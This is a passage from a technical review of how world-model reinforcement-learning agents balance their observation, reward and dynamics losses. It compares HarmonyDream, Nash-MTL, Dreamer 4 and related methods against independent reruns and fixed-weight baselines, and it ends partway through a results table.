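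Navon and colleagues found that a similar shortcut dramatically worsened Nash-MTL's performance. They recommend recomputing the weights only once every few steps. This made training up to ten times faster on QM9 and five times faster on a set of ten reinforcement-learning tasks, but sometimes noticeably reduced performance. CAGrad can save time by computing gradients for a random subset of the losses, but this would save little time in a world model with three losses.

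*FAMO* (2023) aims to lower all losses at roughly equal rates without computing a separate gradient for each, so its time and memory per step do not grow with the number of losses. A second optimizer adjusts the loss weights, giving more weight to losses that are falling slowly. In a world model, this rule would probably give too much weight to a reward loss at its noise floor, as GradNorm does.

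In Peché and colleagues' comparison, FAMO gave more weight to the regression tasks, and the average classification score dropped to 0.7078, below the 0.7771 of separate networks. Despite the extra weight, the regression error was slightly higher than with equal weights.

### Noise and unstable weights

The guarantees for MGDA assume exact gradients, but a training program estimates them from small batches. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites 2022 work showing that MGDA can fail to converge with such estimates.

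The weights depend on the same noise as the gradients they multiply, which can bias the average update. Suppose that along one direction the observation gradient is 1 and the true reward gradient is −0.1. The two are opposed, so MGDA should stop. But suppose noise makes the measured reward gradient −0.4 in half the batches and 0.2 in the other half. MGDA's update is then 0 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. The average update is 0.1, so the parameters keep drifting in a direction that raises the true reward loss.

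Noise can make PCGrad correct conflicts that do not exist in the expected gradients. In a network with millions of parameters, independent random gradients are nearly at right angles, so each false conflict should change the update only slightly. But Elich and colleagues found that gradients conflict about as often between images as between tasks, so much of what PCGrad corrects may have little to do with competition between the losses.

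Nash-MTL's weights become unstable when a gradient is very short or nearly opposed to another. When the cosine between two gradients is −0.99, both weights are ten times as large as when the gradients are at right angles. If a batch contains almost no reward information and the reward gradient's norm ‖g_r‖ is 0.001, the reward weight is at least 700. Free bits can make a loss's gradient zero, and then no finite weight for that loss satisfies the Nash-MTL equation. Ma and colleagues saw extreme weights when they tried Nash-MTL in a world model.

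### Do the losses of one world model conflict?

Ma and colleagues say that conflict is not the main problem in world models, but they give no measurement to support this. In their experiments with fixed reward weights, raising w_r helped a great deal, which is indirect evidence that domination was a serious problem. This result does not rule out conflict, because a larger reward weight would also have ended the harm in the conflict case above.

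Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, write that a world model's losses for dynamics, reward and policy can conflict even within a single task. They cite only the HarmonyDream paper by Ma and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence on opposite sides. The papers also deal with different losses, since Ma and colleagues are concerned with image reconstruction and reward, while Pu and colleagues work with UniZero, an implicit model that predicts latent states, rewards, values and policies.

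Some pairs of losses are meant to conflict. If a shape jumps to a random place at every step, recording its position lowers the observation loss but raises the dynamics loss. KL balancing and free bits already limit this conflict.

The observation and reward losses are less likely to conflict while the latent state has enough capacity for the information relevant to both. In the two-factor toy case, their gradients on the encoder start out nearly at right angles, because the observation gradient mainly strengthens the large factor and the reward gradient strengthens only the reward factor. The gradients become opposed later, when the two factors compete for the single latent dimension. If the model then discards the reward factor completely, the best reward head does not use the latent state and sends no gradient back to the encoder. Low measured conflict late in training could therefore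 mean that the model has already discarded the reward factor.

A researcher could check whether the losses conflict in a particular model by backpropagating each one separately at several stages of training and computing the cosines between their gradients on the encoder and the transition model. Small batches would understate the conflict because their gradients are noisy. If independent noise accounts for half of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.6 appears as −0.3. Comparing gradients of the same loss on different batches would show how much of each gradient is noise.

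### Conflict between games in ScaleZero

Pu and colleagues did measure cosines, but between different games. They first trained a single UniZero model on eight Atari games. It learned Pong quickly, but in harder games such as Seaquest its score rose and then collapsed. During the collapse, many neurons became inactive and the latent state grew abnormally large. Pu and colleagues attribute this partly to domination, with the gradients of easy games overwhelming those of hard ones, and partly to interference between the games' representations. The timing is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

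They then tried several changes. One was MoCo, a relative of MGDA that reduces the noise by averaging each game's gradient over many steps before computing the weights. It made each training step about 40% slower and helped in some games but not others. The most consistent improvement came from a mixture of experts, which replaces part of each transformer layer with several parallel subnetworks. In the resulting model, ScaleZero, a router sends each input to one of eight experts, and a ninth expert processes every input.

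Pu and colleagues measured conflict as the most negative cosine between the gradients of any two of the eight games. Conflict was milder in the expert layers than in the ordinary layers they replaced, and also milder at the input to those layers. There was no clear difference at the output of the image encoder, which all the games share. Nearly all the conflict within the expert layers was in the ninth expert.

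Part of this reduction follows from how they measured it. If two games use different experts, each game's gradient on the other's expert counts as zero, so those parameters contribute nothing to the dot product. Pu and colleagues formalize this idea by proving that the conflict in the layer is at most the worst conflict on any single expert times a factor that measures how much the two games' routes overlap. The factor is 0 if the games share no experts and 1 if they always use the same one, so the benefit depends on what the router learns.

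ScaleZero roughly matched separate UniZero models trained on one task each:

| Benchmark | UniZero, one model per task | UniZero, one model for all tasks | ScaleZero, one model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, mean (human = 1) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 26 Atari games, median | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 18 control tasks, mean | 787.2 | not reported | 769.7 |
| 18 control tasks, median | 875.1 | not reported | 887.3 |

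ScaleZero also equalled the separate models on three of four text adventures and scored slightly lower on the fourth. On Atari, it improved on the shared UniZero model only in the mean, and reduced conflict may not be the only cause. ScaleZero has 366 million parameters, compared with 160 million for the shared UniZero model, although each input passes through a similar number of transformer parameters in both. It also uses a different image encoder and normalizes the latent state differently.

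A mixture of experts can route two games to different experts because their inputs differ, but it does much less to prevent conflict between the losses of one world model. ScaleZero predicts the next latent state and the reward from the same latent state and action, so the gradients of both losses pass through the same experts.

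## Do adaptive weights beat tuned constants?

An adaptive method may help because it finds better loss weights than the default of 1, or because it keeps changing the weights during training. A designer who already knows good constants would benefit only from the continued changes. Most experiments on world models compare adaptive weights with the default, so they cannot separate the two effects.

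### HarmonyDream against the default weights

HarmonyDream has the most evidence of any adaptive method for world models. Ma and colleagues added it to two Dreamer agents and compared each with the same agent at its usual weights:

| Benchmark | Base agent | Tasks | Result with HarmonyDream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-world | DreamerV2 | six robot-arm tasks | better on all six; over 75% success on Push and over 90% on Assembly |
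| RLBench | DreamerV2 | Push Button, Reach Target | final success 28 percentage points higher on Push Button, 50 on Reach Target |
| DMC Remastered | DreamerV2 | Cheetah Run, Walker Run, Cartpole Balance | large improvement |
| Minecraft | DreamerV3 | Hunt Cow | large improvement |
| Atari 100K | DreamerV3 | 26 games | mean score 136.5% of a human's instead of 108%; median 67.1% instead of 42% |

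HarmonyDream averaged five runs per task on the robot and Atari benchmarks. The method also made DreamerV3 learn faster on four Meta-world tasks and perform better on RLBench.

The choice of tasks matters when reading these results. With limited computing power, Ma and colleagues picked six of Meta-world's 50 tasks, two from each of three difficulty levels. They had discovered the domination problem on three of the six (Lever Pull, Handle Pull Side and Hammer), so Push, Assembly and Sweep Into are a more independent test. DreamerV2 had learned nothing useful on Push and Assembly, so the large difference on those two tasks is unlikely to be noise. Most RLBench tasks are too hard for DreamerV2 with or without HarmonyDream, so they chose two relatively easy ones and gave both agents a reward at every step.

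### Where the Atari gain comes from

The Atari 100K benchmark allows an agent 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. To compare games with very different scoring, researchers convert each score to a human-normalized score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

A random player scores 0% and the human reference player scores 100%. Scores have no upper limit, so a single game can have a large effect on the mean.

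In Ma and colleagues' results, about half of HarmonyDream's gain in mean score over DreamerV3 comes from one game, Gopher. The score there rose from 4,936 to 13,043, or from about 217% to 594% of the human score. This accounts for 14.5 of the 28.5 percentage points gained in the mean over all 26 games. The mean over the other 25 games rose by about 15 points.

The median also depends on a single game, even though medians normally resist outliers. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th scores, which belong to Hero and Up N Down both with and without HarmonyDream. Hero's score rose only from 37% to 41%, while Up N Down's rose from 46% to 93%, so Up N Down accounts for more than nine-tenths of the rise in the median.

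Ma and colleagues say that HarmonyDream matched or beat DreamerV3 in 23 games, presumably counting drops of up to about 6% as matches, since the listed scores are higher in 18 games, equal in one and lower in seven. The results still favour HarmonyDream, but less strikingly than the averages suggest.

### An independent rerun

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, use HarmonyDream as a baseline for their method, which trains a world model to predict which parts of an image will change. They reran HarmonyDream themselves, so many of its scores differ from the original ones. They added its loss to a PyTorch version of DreamerV3, followed the recommendations of Ma and colleagues, and averaged five runs per game.

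HarmonyDream's gain over DreamerV3 was much smaller. The mean score rose from 115.0% to 120.0% and the median from 57.5% to 63.4%. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, rose from 52.1% to 56.1%. HarmonyDream scored higher in 16 games and lower in 10.

Gopher again had the largest effect, its score rising from 4,074.9 to 9,564.7. The mean over the other 25 games fell by about 5 points. Up N Down, which had lifted the original median, dropped from 20,183.2 to 10,007.1.

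Excluding Freeway, where the original scores were equal, the two experiments agree on the direction of the change in 13 of 25 games, about as many as expected by chance. However, many of the differences are tiny, and the baselines vary a great deal. DreamerV3's score in Up N Down is 7,667 in its designers' results, 5,636 in the reproduction by Ma and colleagues, and 20,183 in the one by Peng and colleagues. Changing the implementation affected the score in this game more than changing the loss weights did.

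Some of the gains did hold up. The three games that Ma and colleagues had singled out for their small objects improved in both experiments:

| Game | Original: DreamerV3 | Original: HarmonyDream | Rerun: DreamerV3 | Rerun: HarmonyDream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 53 | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| Qbert | 2,872 | 3,933 | 873.2 | 1,863.3 |
| Gopher | 4,936 | 13,043 | 4,074.9 | 9,564.7 |

HarmonyDream therefore seems to help DreamerV3 considerably in a few Atari games and to make little consistent difference in most of the others.

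Peng and colleagues also use HarmonyDream's learned weights in EADream, the DreamerV3-based version of their method. EADream's mean score of 129.0% is 14 points above DreamerV3's but only 9 points above HarmonyDream's. The 9-point difference is a better estimate of what their own additions contribute.

### Results in other world models

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the learned weights in *Enhancing Memory and Imagination Consistency in Diffusion-based World Models* by removing them from EDELINE, the diffusion-based model that lost track of small characters without balancing. EDELINE's mean score was 186.6% with the learned weights and 167.4% without them. Their table also includes HarmonyDream's scores, but these match the published ones to within rounding, so only the EDELINE ablation is new evidence.

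Here is how the three Atari experiments compare:

| | Ma and colleagues, DreamerV3 | Peng and colleagues, DreamerV3 | Lee and colleagues, EDELINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per game | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean without learned weights | 108% | 115.0% | 167.4% |
| Mean with learned weights | 136.5% | 120.0% | 186.6% |
| Games higher, equal, lower | 18, 1, 7 | 16, 0, 10 | 18, 1, 7 |
| Change in Gopher, percentage points | +376 | +255 | −87 |
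| Mean change in the other 25 games, percentage points | +15 | −5 | +23 |

EDELINE's improvement does not depend on one game. Road Runner, Bank Heist, James Bond and Krull each gained between 92 and 112 points, and Kung Fu Master gained 77:

| Game | EDELINE without learned weights | EDELINE with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 23,272.5 | 32,020.0 |
| Bank Heist | 139.8 | 854.0 |
| James Bond | 527.5 | 784.3 |
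| Krull | 8,762.7 | 9,748.8 |
| Kung Fu Master | 14,088.5 | 31,448.0 |

EDELINE gained most from learned weights on Bank Heist and Road Runner, but in the rerun by Peng and colleagues, results on both games were worse with them. Whether learned weights help seems to depend on the model as well as the game, and possibly on chance, since EDELINE had only three runs per game.

*DyMoDreamer* tested HarmonyDream's loss in four games and reported poor results in Krull, Boxing and Road Runner; the fourth was Pong. In the original HarmonyDream experiment, DreamerV3's score had changed by less than 6% in each of these games. The test could therefore reveal harm, but it left out the games where HarmonyDream had helped most.

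The fixed weights in DyMoDreamer were also a strong baseline. They were 1 for most losses, 0.5 for training the transition model to predict the encodings, and 0.1 for making the encodings predictable. With these constants, the agent's mean over all 26 games was 156.6%, well above HarmonyDream's 136.5%. Architecture accounts for much of that difference, but the result still shows that an agent can do well on this benchmark without adaptive weights.

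The number of learned weights may explain why EDELINE gained and DyMoDreamer did not. EDELINE learned two, while DyMoDreamer learned five, including one for the loss on predicting the end of an episode. Episode endings are rare and often easy to predict, so this loss can become very small. If it fell to 0.001, HarmonyDream's rectified formula would give it a weight of about 31. Training DyMoDreamer with learned weights for only the observation and reward losses would test this explanation.

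*Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang and colleagues) uses HarmonyDream's loss to balance whole games against each other. Its single agent reached a mean Atari score of 110.4%, close to the 114.2% of 26 separately trained STORM agents, with half as many parameters. On Meta-world, it succeeded in 74.5% of attempts within 300,000 steps. The agent also has separate image encoders for groups of games and a mixture of expert networks, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the loss weights.

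### Comparisons with hand-tuned weights

Ma and colleagues compared HarmonyDream with hand-tuned constants for DreamerV2. On Meta-world, they used the better of w_r = 10 and w_r = 100 for each task, with w_o = 1. On DMC Remastered, they used only w_r = 100. HarmonyDream did better on most tasks, but not all.

Trying two values a factor of ten apart is a very small search, and trying only one is hardly a search. The best constant for a task could easily be an untested value such as 30. HarmonyDream can reach such intermediate values. In the earlier example with L_o = 25 and L_r = 0.25, its weights had a ratio of 41. It may therefore have outperformed the constants because it found a better value between 10 and 100, in which case a finer search would have closed the gap.

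The hand-tuned agents also kept the dynamics weight w_d fixed, while HarmonyDream adjusted it. In a separate ablation, HarmonyDream did slightly better when it adjusted w_d than when it held w_d at 1. A fair search over constants would also tune w_d, which would take many more runs.

Another comparison uses DreamerPro, which has a hand-set reward weight of 1,000. With HarmonyDream's loss, it learned faster on DMC Remastered and did better on average. But HarmonyDream also learned separate weights for the dynamics loss and for DreamerPro's two observation losses, so the improvement may have come from any of these changes. A reward weight of 1,000 may also not have been the best constant for this benchmark.

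In these experiments, HarmonyDream did at least as well as a rough manual search on most tasks, using a single training run per task. The experiments do not show that changing the weights during training is better than using the best constants throughout.

A direct test would be to train an agent with HarmonyDream, then train new agents with each weight fixed at its average from that run. If the new agents did as well, the benefit would come from the weights' values and not from adapting them during training. The GradNorm experiments make this outcome plausible, since fixed weights tended to do better the closer they were to GradNorm's averages, though none matched GradNorm.

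### Comparisons with other adaptive methods

Ma and colleagues also compared HarmonyDream with uncertainty weighting, Dynamic Weight Average and Nash-MTL on three tasks: Lever Pull from Meta-world, Push Button from RLBench and Cheetah Run from DMC Remastered. HarmonyDream was the most effective overall. Nash-MTL produced similar results on Lever Pull but did poorly on the other two tasks, where its loss weights became extreme. Ma and colleagues report that Nash-MTL's weights tend to collapse towards zero without careful tuning of its internal optimizer.

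The other two methods were weak baselines for this problem. Ma and colleagues used the per-pixel form of uncertainty weighting, which makes the image loss dominate even more. The common form, with one log term per loss, would probably have performed much closer to HarmonyDream. Dynamic Weight Average does not account for the size of the losses, so when one loss is 100 times larger than another, it behaves much like equal weighting.

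Nash-MTL's result on Lever Pull is more informative, because the method works from gradients instead of loss sizes, yet it did about as well as HarmonyDream when its weights stayed stable. This suggests that different ways of correcting the imbalance can work, and that stability may matter more than which quantity a method equalizes. However, one task is too few to rank the methods.

### The case for fixed weights

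Researchers in multi-task learning have raised the broader objection that many adaptive methods beat only badly tuned baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) tested the simplest baseline, unitary scalarization, which adds the task losses with equal weights and minimizes the sum.

"In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning" compared an equally weighted sum of the losses with specialized methods, including MGDA and PCGrad, on three image datasets and on reinforcement learning. The image tasks were recognizing overlapping digits, labelling attributes of faces, and labelling street scenes and estimating their depth. In reinforcement learning, one agent had to learn 10 or 50 Meta-World tasks. When all the methods could use standard techniques from single-task training that reduce overfitting, such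 as dropout and weight decay, the equally weighted sum matched or beat the specialized methods.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that many specialized methods work partly as regularizers, which limit how closely a network fits its training data. If so, a baseline without other regularization would look worse than it should. This explanation has limited relevance to a neglected reward in a world model, where the network fits the reward too poorly.

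In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the constant weights in large experiments on vision tasks and on language tasks, including machine translation. Each choice of constants gives a different compromise between the tasks, and these compromises form a curve. A suitable set of constants can match any result on the curve, so an adaptive method is an improvement only if it lands beyond the curve, with better results on one task and no loss on the others.

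"Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?" found that multi-task optimization methods gave no improvement beyond what ordinary training with weighted losses could achieve. It also warns that common training mistakes can produce poor results, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable. For example, a method that appears to beat constant weights may have had a better learning rate.

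### Replies and later comparisons

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied with a theoretical argument in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They proved that in linear networks too small to fit all their tasks at once, constant weights cannot in general reach every Pareto-optimal solution, and that the missed solutions tend to be the balanced ones. In experiments on a real dataset, specialized methods found balanced solutions that weighted sums missed.

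The two-factor toy case has a similar limitation, since no constant weights favour a mixture of the two factors over both pure solutions.

This argument supports gradient-based methods such as MGDA, which can stop at a mixture, but not HarmonyDream. With σ at its best value, each loss's contribution to HarmonyDream's objective is a concave function of the loss, so it rises more and more slowly as the loss grows. Both losses change linearly along the line of mixtures, so the total is also concave there and is lowest at one end. HarmonyDream therefore cannot stop at a mixture either. A mixture also would not be ideal in this example, because the robot needs only the reward factor.

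*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) uses population-based training to reduce the compute needed to search for constants. The method trains several copies of a network with different loss weights and periodically replaces the weaker copies with altered versions of the stronger ones. It can find good weights for many tasks at once, but the weights change during training, so the result is a schedule rather than a single set of constants.

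Kirchdorfer and colleagues reported in 2024 that their closed-form version of uncertainty weighting performed about as well as a brute-force search over constant weights. They also found that the choice of weighting method mattered less in larger networks. On this evidence, the main advantage of adaptive weights is that they match the results of a good search with less computation.

The comparisons from 2026 are mixed and give little reason to expect more from adaptive weights. PCGrad barely improved on equal weights in the *World of Tanks* study by Peché and colleagues, and GradNorm did worse than a fixed mixture in the language models of Jiang and colleagues. The return-dependent weight of Lu and colleagues gave a small gain, but only over a constant of 1.

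### How far the challenge applies to world models

Equal weights are a reasonable choice when the losses are already similar in size. For example, a network that labels forty attributes of a face adds up forty losses of the same type, and a translation model uses the same loss for every language. Losses in such benchmarks rarely differ by a factor of hundreds. Differences that large do occur when tasks have different units, as in the street-scene network of Kendall and colleagues, whose learned weights differed by a factor of about 270.

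A world model that sums its errors over 12,288 pixel values is closer to this exception, so the finding by Kurin and colleagues that equal weights are good enough does not transfer well. In the Meta-world experiments by Ma and colleagues, raising the reward weight to 10 or 100 made DreamerV2 learn much faster, which directly contradicts that finding. Kurin and colleagues also used Meta-world, but their agent balanced different robot tasks that all had the same kind of loss, while Ma and colleagues balanced images against rewards within one task.

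The molecular-property experiments of Navon and colleagues suggest that a simple method can capture most of the benefit of a sophisticated one when losses differ greatly in scale. Equal weights did badly in these experiments, but a simple baseline that is unaffected by scale achieved about 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over equal weights.

Xin and colleagues' conclusion about tuned constants is harder to dismiss. Nothing about a world model guarantees that changing weights will beat the best fixed ones. The agent's data changes during training, which could make the best weights drift, and constants cannot follow that drift. But the data also changed in Kurin and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, where equal weights still performed well. Changing data alone therefore does not make adaptive weights necessary.

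World models also differ from ordinary multi-task learning in what counts as success. In multi-task learning, every task matters, so a method that only moves to another point on the trade-off curve has not improved anything. The user of a world model usually cares about the agent's return and will accept slightly worse images, so picking the right point on the curve is valuable in itself, particularly if the method can do it without a search.

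Searching for good weights is slow because each candidate set needs complete training runs. The weights affect what the agent learns to do, and therefore what data it collects. *DyMoDreamer* takes about 5.5 hours to train on one Atari game with one GPU, so testing one set of weights on 26 games with five runs each would take about 30 days. Lee and colleagues report 2.9 days for a run of EDELINE, so testing one set on 26 games would take about 226 days, even with only three runs per game.

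On a physical robot, the search for a good constant also uses up real trials. Suppose w_r = 10 lets the robot learn a task in half as many trials as the default, w_r = 1. Trying both values to find this out takes more trials than a single run with the default. An adaptive method that finds a similar weight in its first run saves trials even if its final performance is no better than the tuned constant's.

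A designer can reduce the work of tuning by choosing constants on a few tasks and reusing them on others. Peng and colleagues chose their method's settings on six Atari games, then applied them to other games and benchmarks. One of these settings reduces the weight of pixels where nothing has changed. Halving that weight gave a mean score of 250% on the six games, compared with 213% at full weight and 208% at zero weight. These scores somewhat overstate the benefit of the chosen value, because the same games were used for both tuning and testing. Still, this constant made a larger difference on those games than HarmonyDream's weights made across the full benchmark in the same study.

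Reusing a constant works only if the new tasks have similar losses, and even Lever Pull and Handle Pull Side did best with different reward weights. Adaptive weights are most useful when a designer has too many different tasks to tune each one. For a single task that will be trained many times, a search over constants may well be worthwhile, and HarmonyDream's learned weights would be a sensible starting point. Five new runs of Lever Pull with those weights held fixed would take about five days on one processor, and would also test whether the adaptation itself had helped.

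## Keeping the losses apart

With constant or adaptive loss weights, the observation and reward losses still train the same encoder and transition model. A designer can instead change the network or the training schedule so that the two losses no longer share those parameters. This ends the competition between them but also removes the benefits of sharing, such as the more accurate reward predictions that DreamerV2 made when it was trained with an observation loss.

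### Dreamer 4's three phases

Dreamer 4 separates the losses mainly by training its parts at different times. A tokenizer first learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them. Hafner and colleagues then freeze the tokenizer and train a dynamics model, a transformer that predicts the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. The reconstruction and prediction losses therefore never update the same weights.

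Reward prediction begins in the second phase. A transformer works on vectors called tokens, and its attention layers let each token draw information from others. Hafner and colleagues add agent tokens, which carry a description of the task. Small output networks use these tokens to predict the recorded rewards and actions up to eight steps ahead. The agent tokens can draw on the image and action tokens, but a mask prevents the reverse. Without the mask, the model could base its video predictions on the task instead of on the agent's actions. For example, if recordings labelled "mine a diamond" usually end with a diamond, the model could predict a diamond whatever the agent does.

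The mask does not shield the dynamics model from the reward loss. It stops information from flowing forward from the agent tokens to the image tokens, but the reward prediction still depends on the image tokens, so its gradient flows back into the layers that process them. Hafner and colleagues therefore keep training on video in this phase, to preserve what the model has already learned. The losses reach these parts:

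| Part | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | image reconstruction | frozen | frozen |
| Dynamics transformer | video prediction | video prediction, reward prediction, imitation of recorded actions | frozen |
| Reward head | absent | reward prediction | frozen |
| Policy head | absent | imitation of recorded actions | reinforcement learning |
| Value head | absent | absent | value prediction |

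The reward loss can thus change the reward head, the agent tokens' own parameters and the dynamics transformer (except its video output layer), but only in phase 2. It can never change the tokenizer. Updating the whole transformer in phase 3 helped slightly more, but it took more computation and required continued training on the video, reward and imitation losses.

In this design, the reward no longer affects how the model represents a frame. In the two-factor toy case, a tokenizer with one latent dimension would keep the irrelevant factor and lose the relevant one, and no reward weight in phase 2 could recover it. A tokenizer that stores more numbers per frame is less likely to lose relevant information. The one in Hansen and Wang's reproduction of Dreamer 4 stores 4,096 numbers for a frame of 150,528 pixel values.

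Even so, their tokenizer failed on unfamiliar scenes. Given a new maze, it could reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it had seen in training. Hansen and Wang then adapted the model to ten new tasks, using 50 recordings of random behaviour for each. Its predicted video was 11.29 decibels worse than repeating the last frame when they trained only the dynamics model, and 2.66 decibels better when they also trained the tokenizer. The tokenizer failed because of missing data rather than a dominant loss, but the result shows that later training can do little about a frozen encoder's mistakes.

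### Finetuning with and without reward gradients

A designer could go further than Dreamer 4 and block the reward gradient from the dynamics model too. That would be worthwhile if the gradient damaged video prediction. Hansen and Wang's finetuning experiment found no significant difference in video quality with and without the reward gradient. It also measured other properties of the model, averaged over the 200 tasks:

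| Measure | Without reward loss | With reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with shuffled actions, relative to true actions (higher means more responsive to actions) | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| Instability of the prediction while the model removes noise (lower is better) | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Disagreement between predictions from different random seeds (lower is better) | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| Change after decoding and re-encoding a predicted frame (lower is better) | 1.306 | 1.318 |

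The differences are small and go in both directions. This evidence suggests that a stop-gradient between the reward head and the dynamics model would have done very little to protect the dynamics model. But the reward loss was normalized and was added only after 180,000 steps of pretraining, so the result may not hold for a model that learns both predictions from the start. An average over 200 tasks could also hide effects on a few of them.

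The experiment also doesn't show whether a stop-gradient would have made the reward predictions less accurate. The version without a reward loss had no reward head, so there are no reward predictions to compare. Testing this would require a third version, with a reward head but no gradient from it into the dynamics model.

### Detached reward heads

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does block this gradient. Its model predicts the observations and rewards that would follow each of eight candidate joint plans for a team of agents, and the team carries out the first step of the best one. The reward model receives the predicted next observation through a stop-gradient, so errors in the predicted reward cannot change the dynamics model.

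The reward loss has a weight of 1, which needs little tuning because under Adam a constant weight cancels out on parameters that receive only one loss. The cancellation is not exact here, since a small extra loss that spreads the work among the reward model's subnetworks also trains some of the same parameters. The reward model is also trained on the kind of imperfect predictions it must score during planning. However, the dynamics model gets no extra correction for the errors that affect the reward most. This matters less than it would in an image model, because MA-WAM predicts the agents' observation vectors directly, without a compressed latent state that could omit information. Across 30 settings, planning with the model raised returns by an average of 22.0% over acting without it, but this gain reflects the whole planner and can't be attributed to the stop-gradient.

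*Horizon Imagination* (2026) likewise uses a small model to predict rewards and episode endings, separate from its large diffusion model of the dynamics. The large model stays general because only the small one contains task-specific parts.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* also detaches the reward predictor so that the world model can be reused across tasks. Its agents first explore out of curiosity or similar motives, and the task reward does not shape the world model during this phase. With input from body sensors, many of these agents went on to match agents trained on the task reward. In Craftax, a version of Crafter played from images, the best reached 51% of the task-trained agents' performance. The blocked gradient can't account for the whole shortfall, because the agents had also collected their data without pursuing the task. To adapt the model to a new task, the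 researchers trained new heads on the frozen model for 5,000 updates, then unfroze it and let the reward gradient update it. This kept the untrained heads' large early errors from disturbing the pretrained model.

### Dividing the latent state

Another approach keeps image reconstruction but gives irrelevant detail its own part of the latent state. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) motivates this with an experiment on Cheetah Run, using world models of three sizes. Model size made little difference to the agent's performance when the background was plain, but when it was complex, features irrelevant to the task consumed most of the model's capacity. The paper's method, TIA, trains a task model and a distractor model. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the two models reconstruct the image together, and a learned mask combines their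 contributions.

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides information more finely. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning environment.) It classifies information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is related to the reward, and counts only information that meets both conditions as useful. The position of a lever that the robot must pull meets both. The robot's shadow is controllable but irrelevant, and a television in the background is neither controllable nor relevant. A bonus that depends only on the weather changes the reward, but the robot can ignore it because no action affects the weather.

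In the examples on its project page, Denoised MDP stored only the positions of the robot and its target as signal, while TIA stored the robot's position as noise and the background as signal. When the camera moved, only TIA stored that movement as signal.

TIA's mistake is possible because the two parts reconstruct the image jointly, so the observation loss can be equally low whichever part represents the robot. Only the reward loss and restrictions on how each part can change over time can determine what goes where. Ma and colleagues argue that reconstruction can therefore still dominate. Denoised MDP leaves the reward weight unchanged, and the reward signal may be too weak to guide the division. Suppose the lever's position ends up in the noise part. The images are reconstructed as well as before, so L_o stays at 25. In the earlier lever example, the reward loss rises by only about 0.1,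 and its gradient is the main one that could move the lever to the correct part.

Ma and colleagues offered this argument to explain why HarmonyDream learned faster than Denoised MDP on their benchmarks. Their second explanation was that Wang and colleagues had added distractors only to irrelevant parts of their control tasks, whereas DMC Remastered also changes the colour of the robot's body, which the useful part has to represent. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but training Denoised MDP with a larger reward weight would, and nothing in either method prevents this.

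Independent tests suggest that the division is unreliable. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) found that TIA and Denoised MDP occasionally succeeded on control tasks with video backgrounds, but their results varied widely and training sometimes failed. One would expect this if a weak signal determines what each part stores. Even a correct division suits only one reward, because information that is noise in one task may be essential in another.

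### RePo's limit on information

The remaining designs remove pixel reconstruction altogether, so they need another reason for the latent state to contain anything. RePo relies on rewards and on the dynamics loss. In the notation used so far, it trains the model to minimize

L_r + β(L_d − ε)

The multiplier β rises when the dynamics loss L_d is above the target ε and falls when it is below. L_d measures how much the new image adds to the latent state beyond what the transition model predicted. A television showing random clips would add a lot at every step, so the model can lower L_d by leaving it out of the latent state, without making its reward predictions worse. A distractor that moves predictably adds little to L_d, so this limit does much less to make the model discard it.

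A constant latent state would reduce L_d to zero. RePo avoids this collapse because a constant state can't predict varying rewards, and because β falls once L_d is below ε, which removes the pressure to compress further. But RePo has the same main weakness as learning from rewards alone. If every reward in the buffer is zero, a constant state minimizes both losses.

RePo learned faster and scored higher than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP and three other methods on six control tasks with video backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of training, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none. A decoder trained afterwards on RePo's latent states could reconstruct the simulated robot but little of the background.

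Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics model now captures only what one task needs, and suggest predicting several rewards at once. Removing the decoder also did not end the tuning, since performance depended heavily on ε and on KL balancing. Ma and colleagues observed that RePo's changing β in effect brings the reward and dynamics losses closer in size, so the method still balances losses, though a different pair.

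### MuDreamer's value and action predictions

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaces DreamerV3's decoder with predictions of the current state's value, as in MuZero, and of the action the agent has just taken. The model infers the action from the new image and the previous latent state. The encoder therefore has to record what the action changed, which gives the model a training signal even when rewards are extremely rare.

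Removing either action or value prediction lowered the mean score over 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds. The score was 784.7 with both, 648.0 without action prediction, 628.8 without value prediction and 505.4 with neither.

On some tasks, the encoder's output still collapsed to a constant. Burchi and Timofte prevented this with batch normalization, which subtracts each feature's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps small differences between images large enough for the rest of the network to use. Without batch normalization, the mean score fell to 689.5.

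The agent's advantage over DreamerV3 was small on plain backgrounds and very large when videos of driving cars replaced them:

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | MuDreamer, plain | DreamerV3, video | MuDreamer, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
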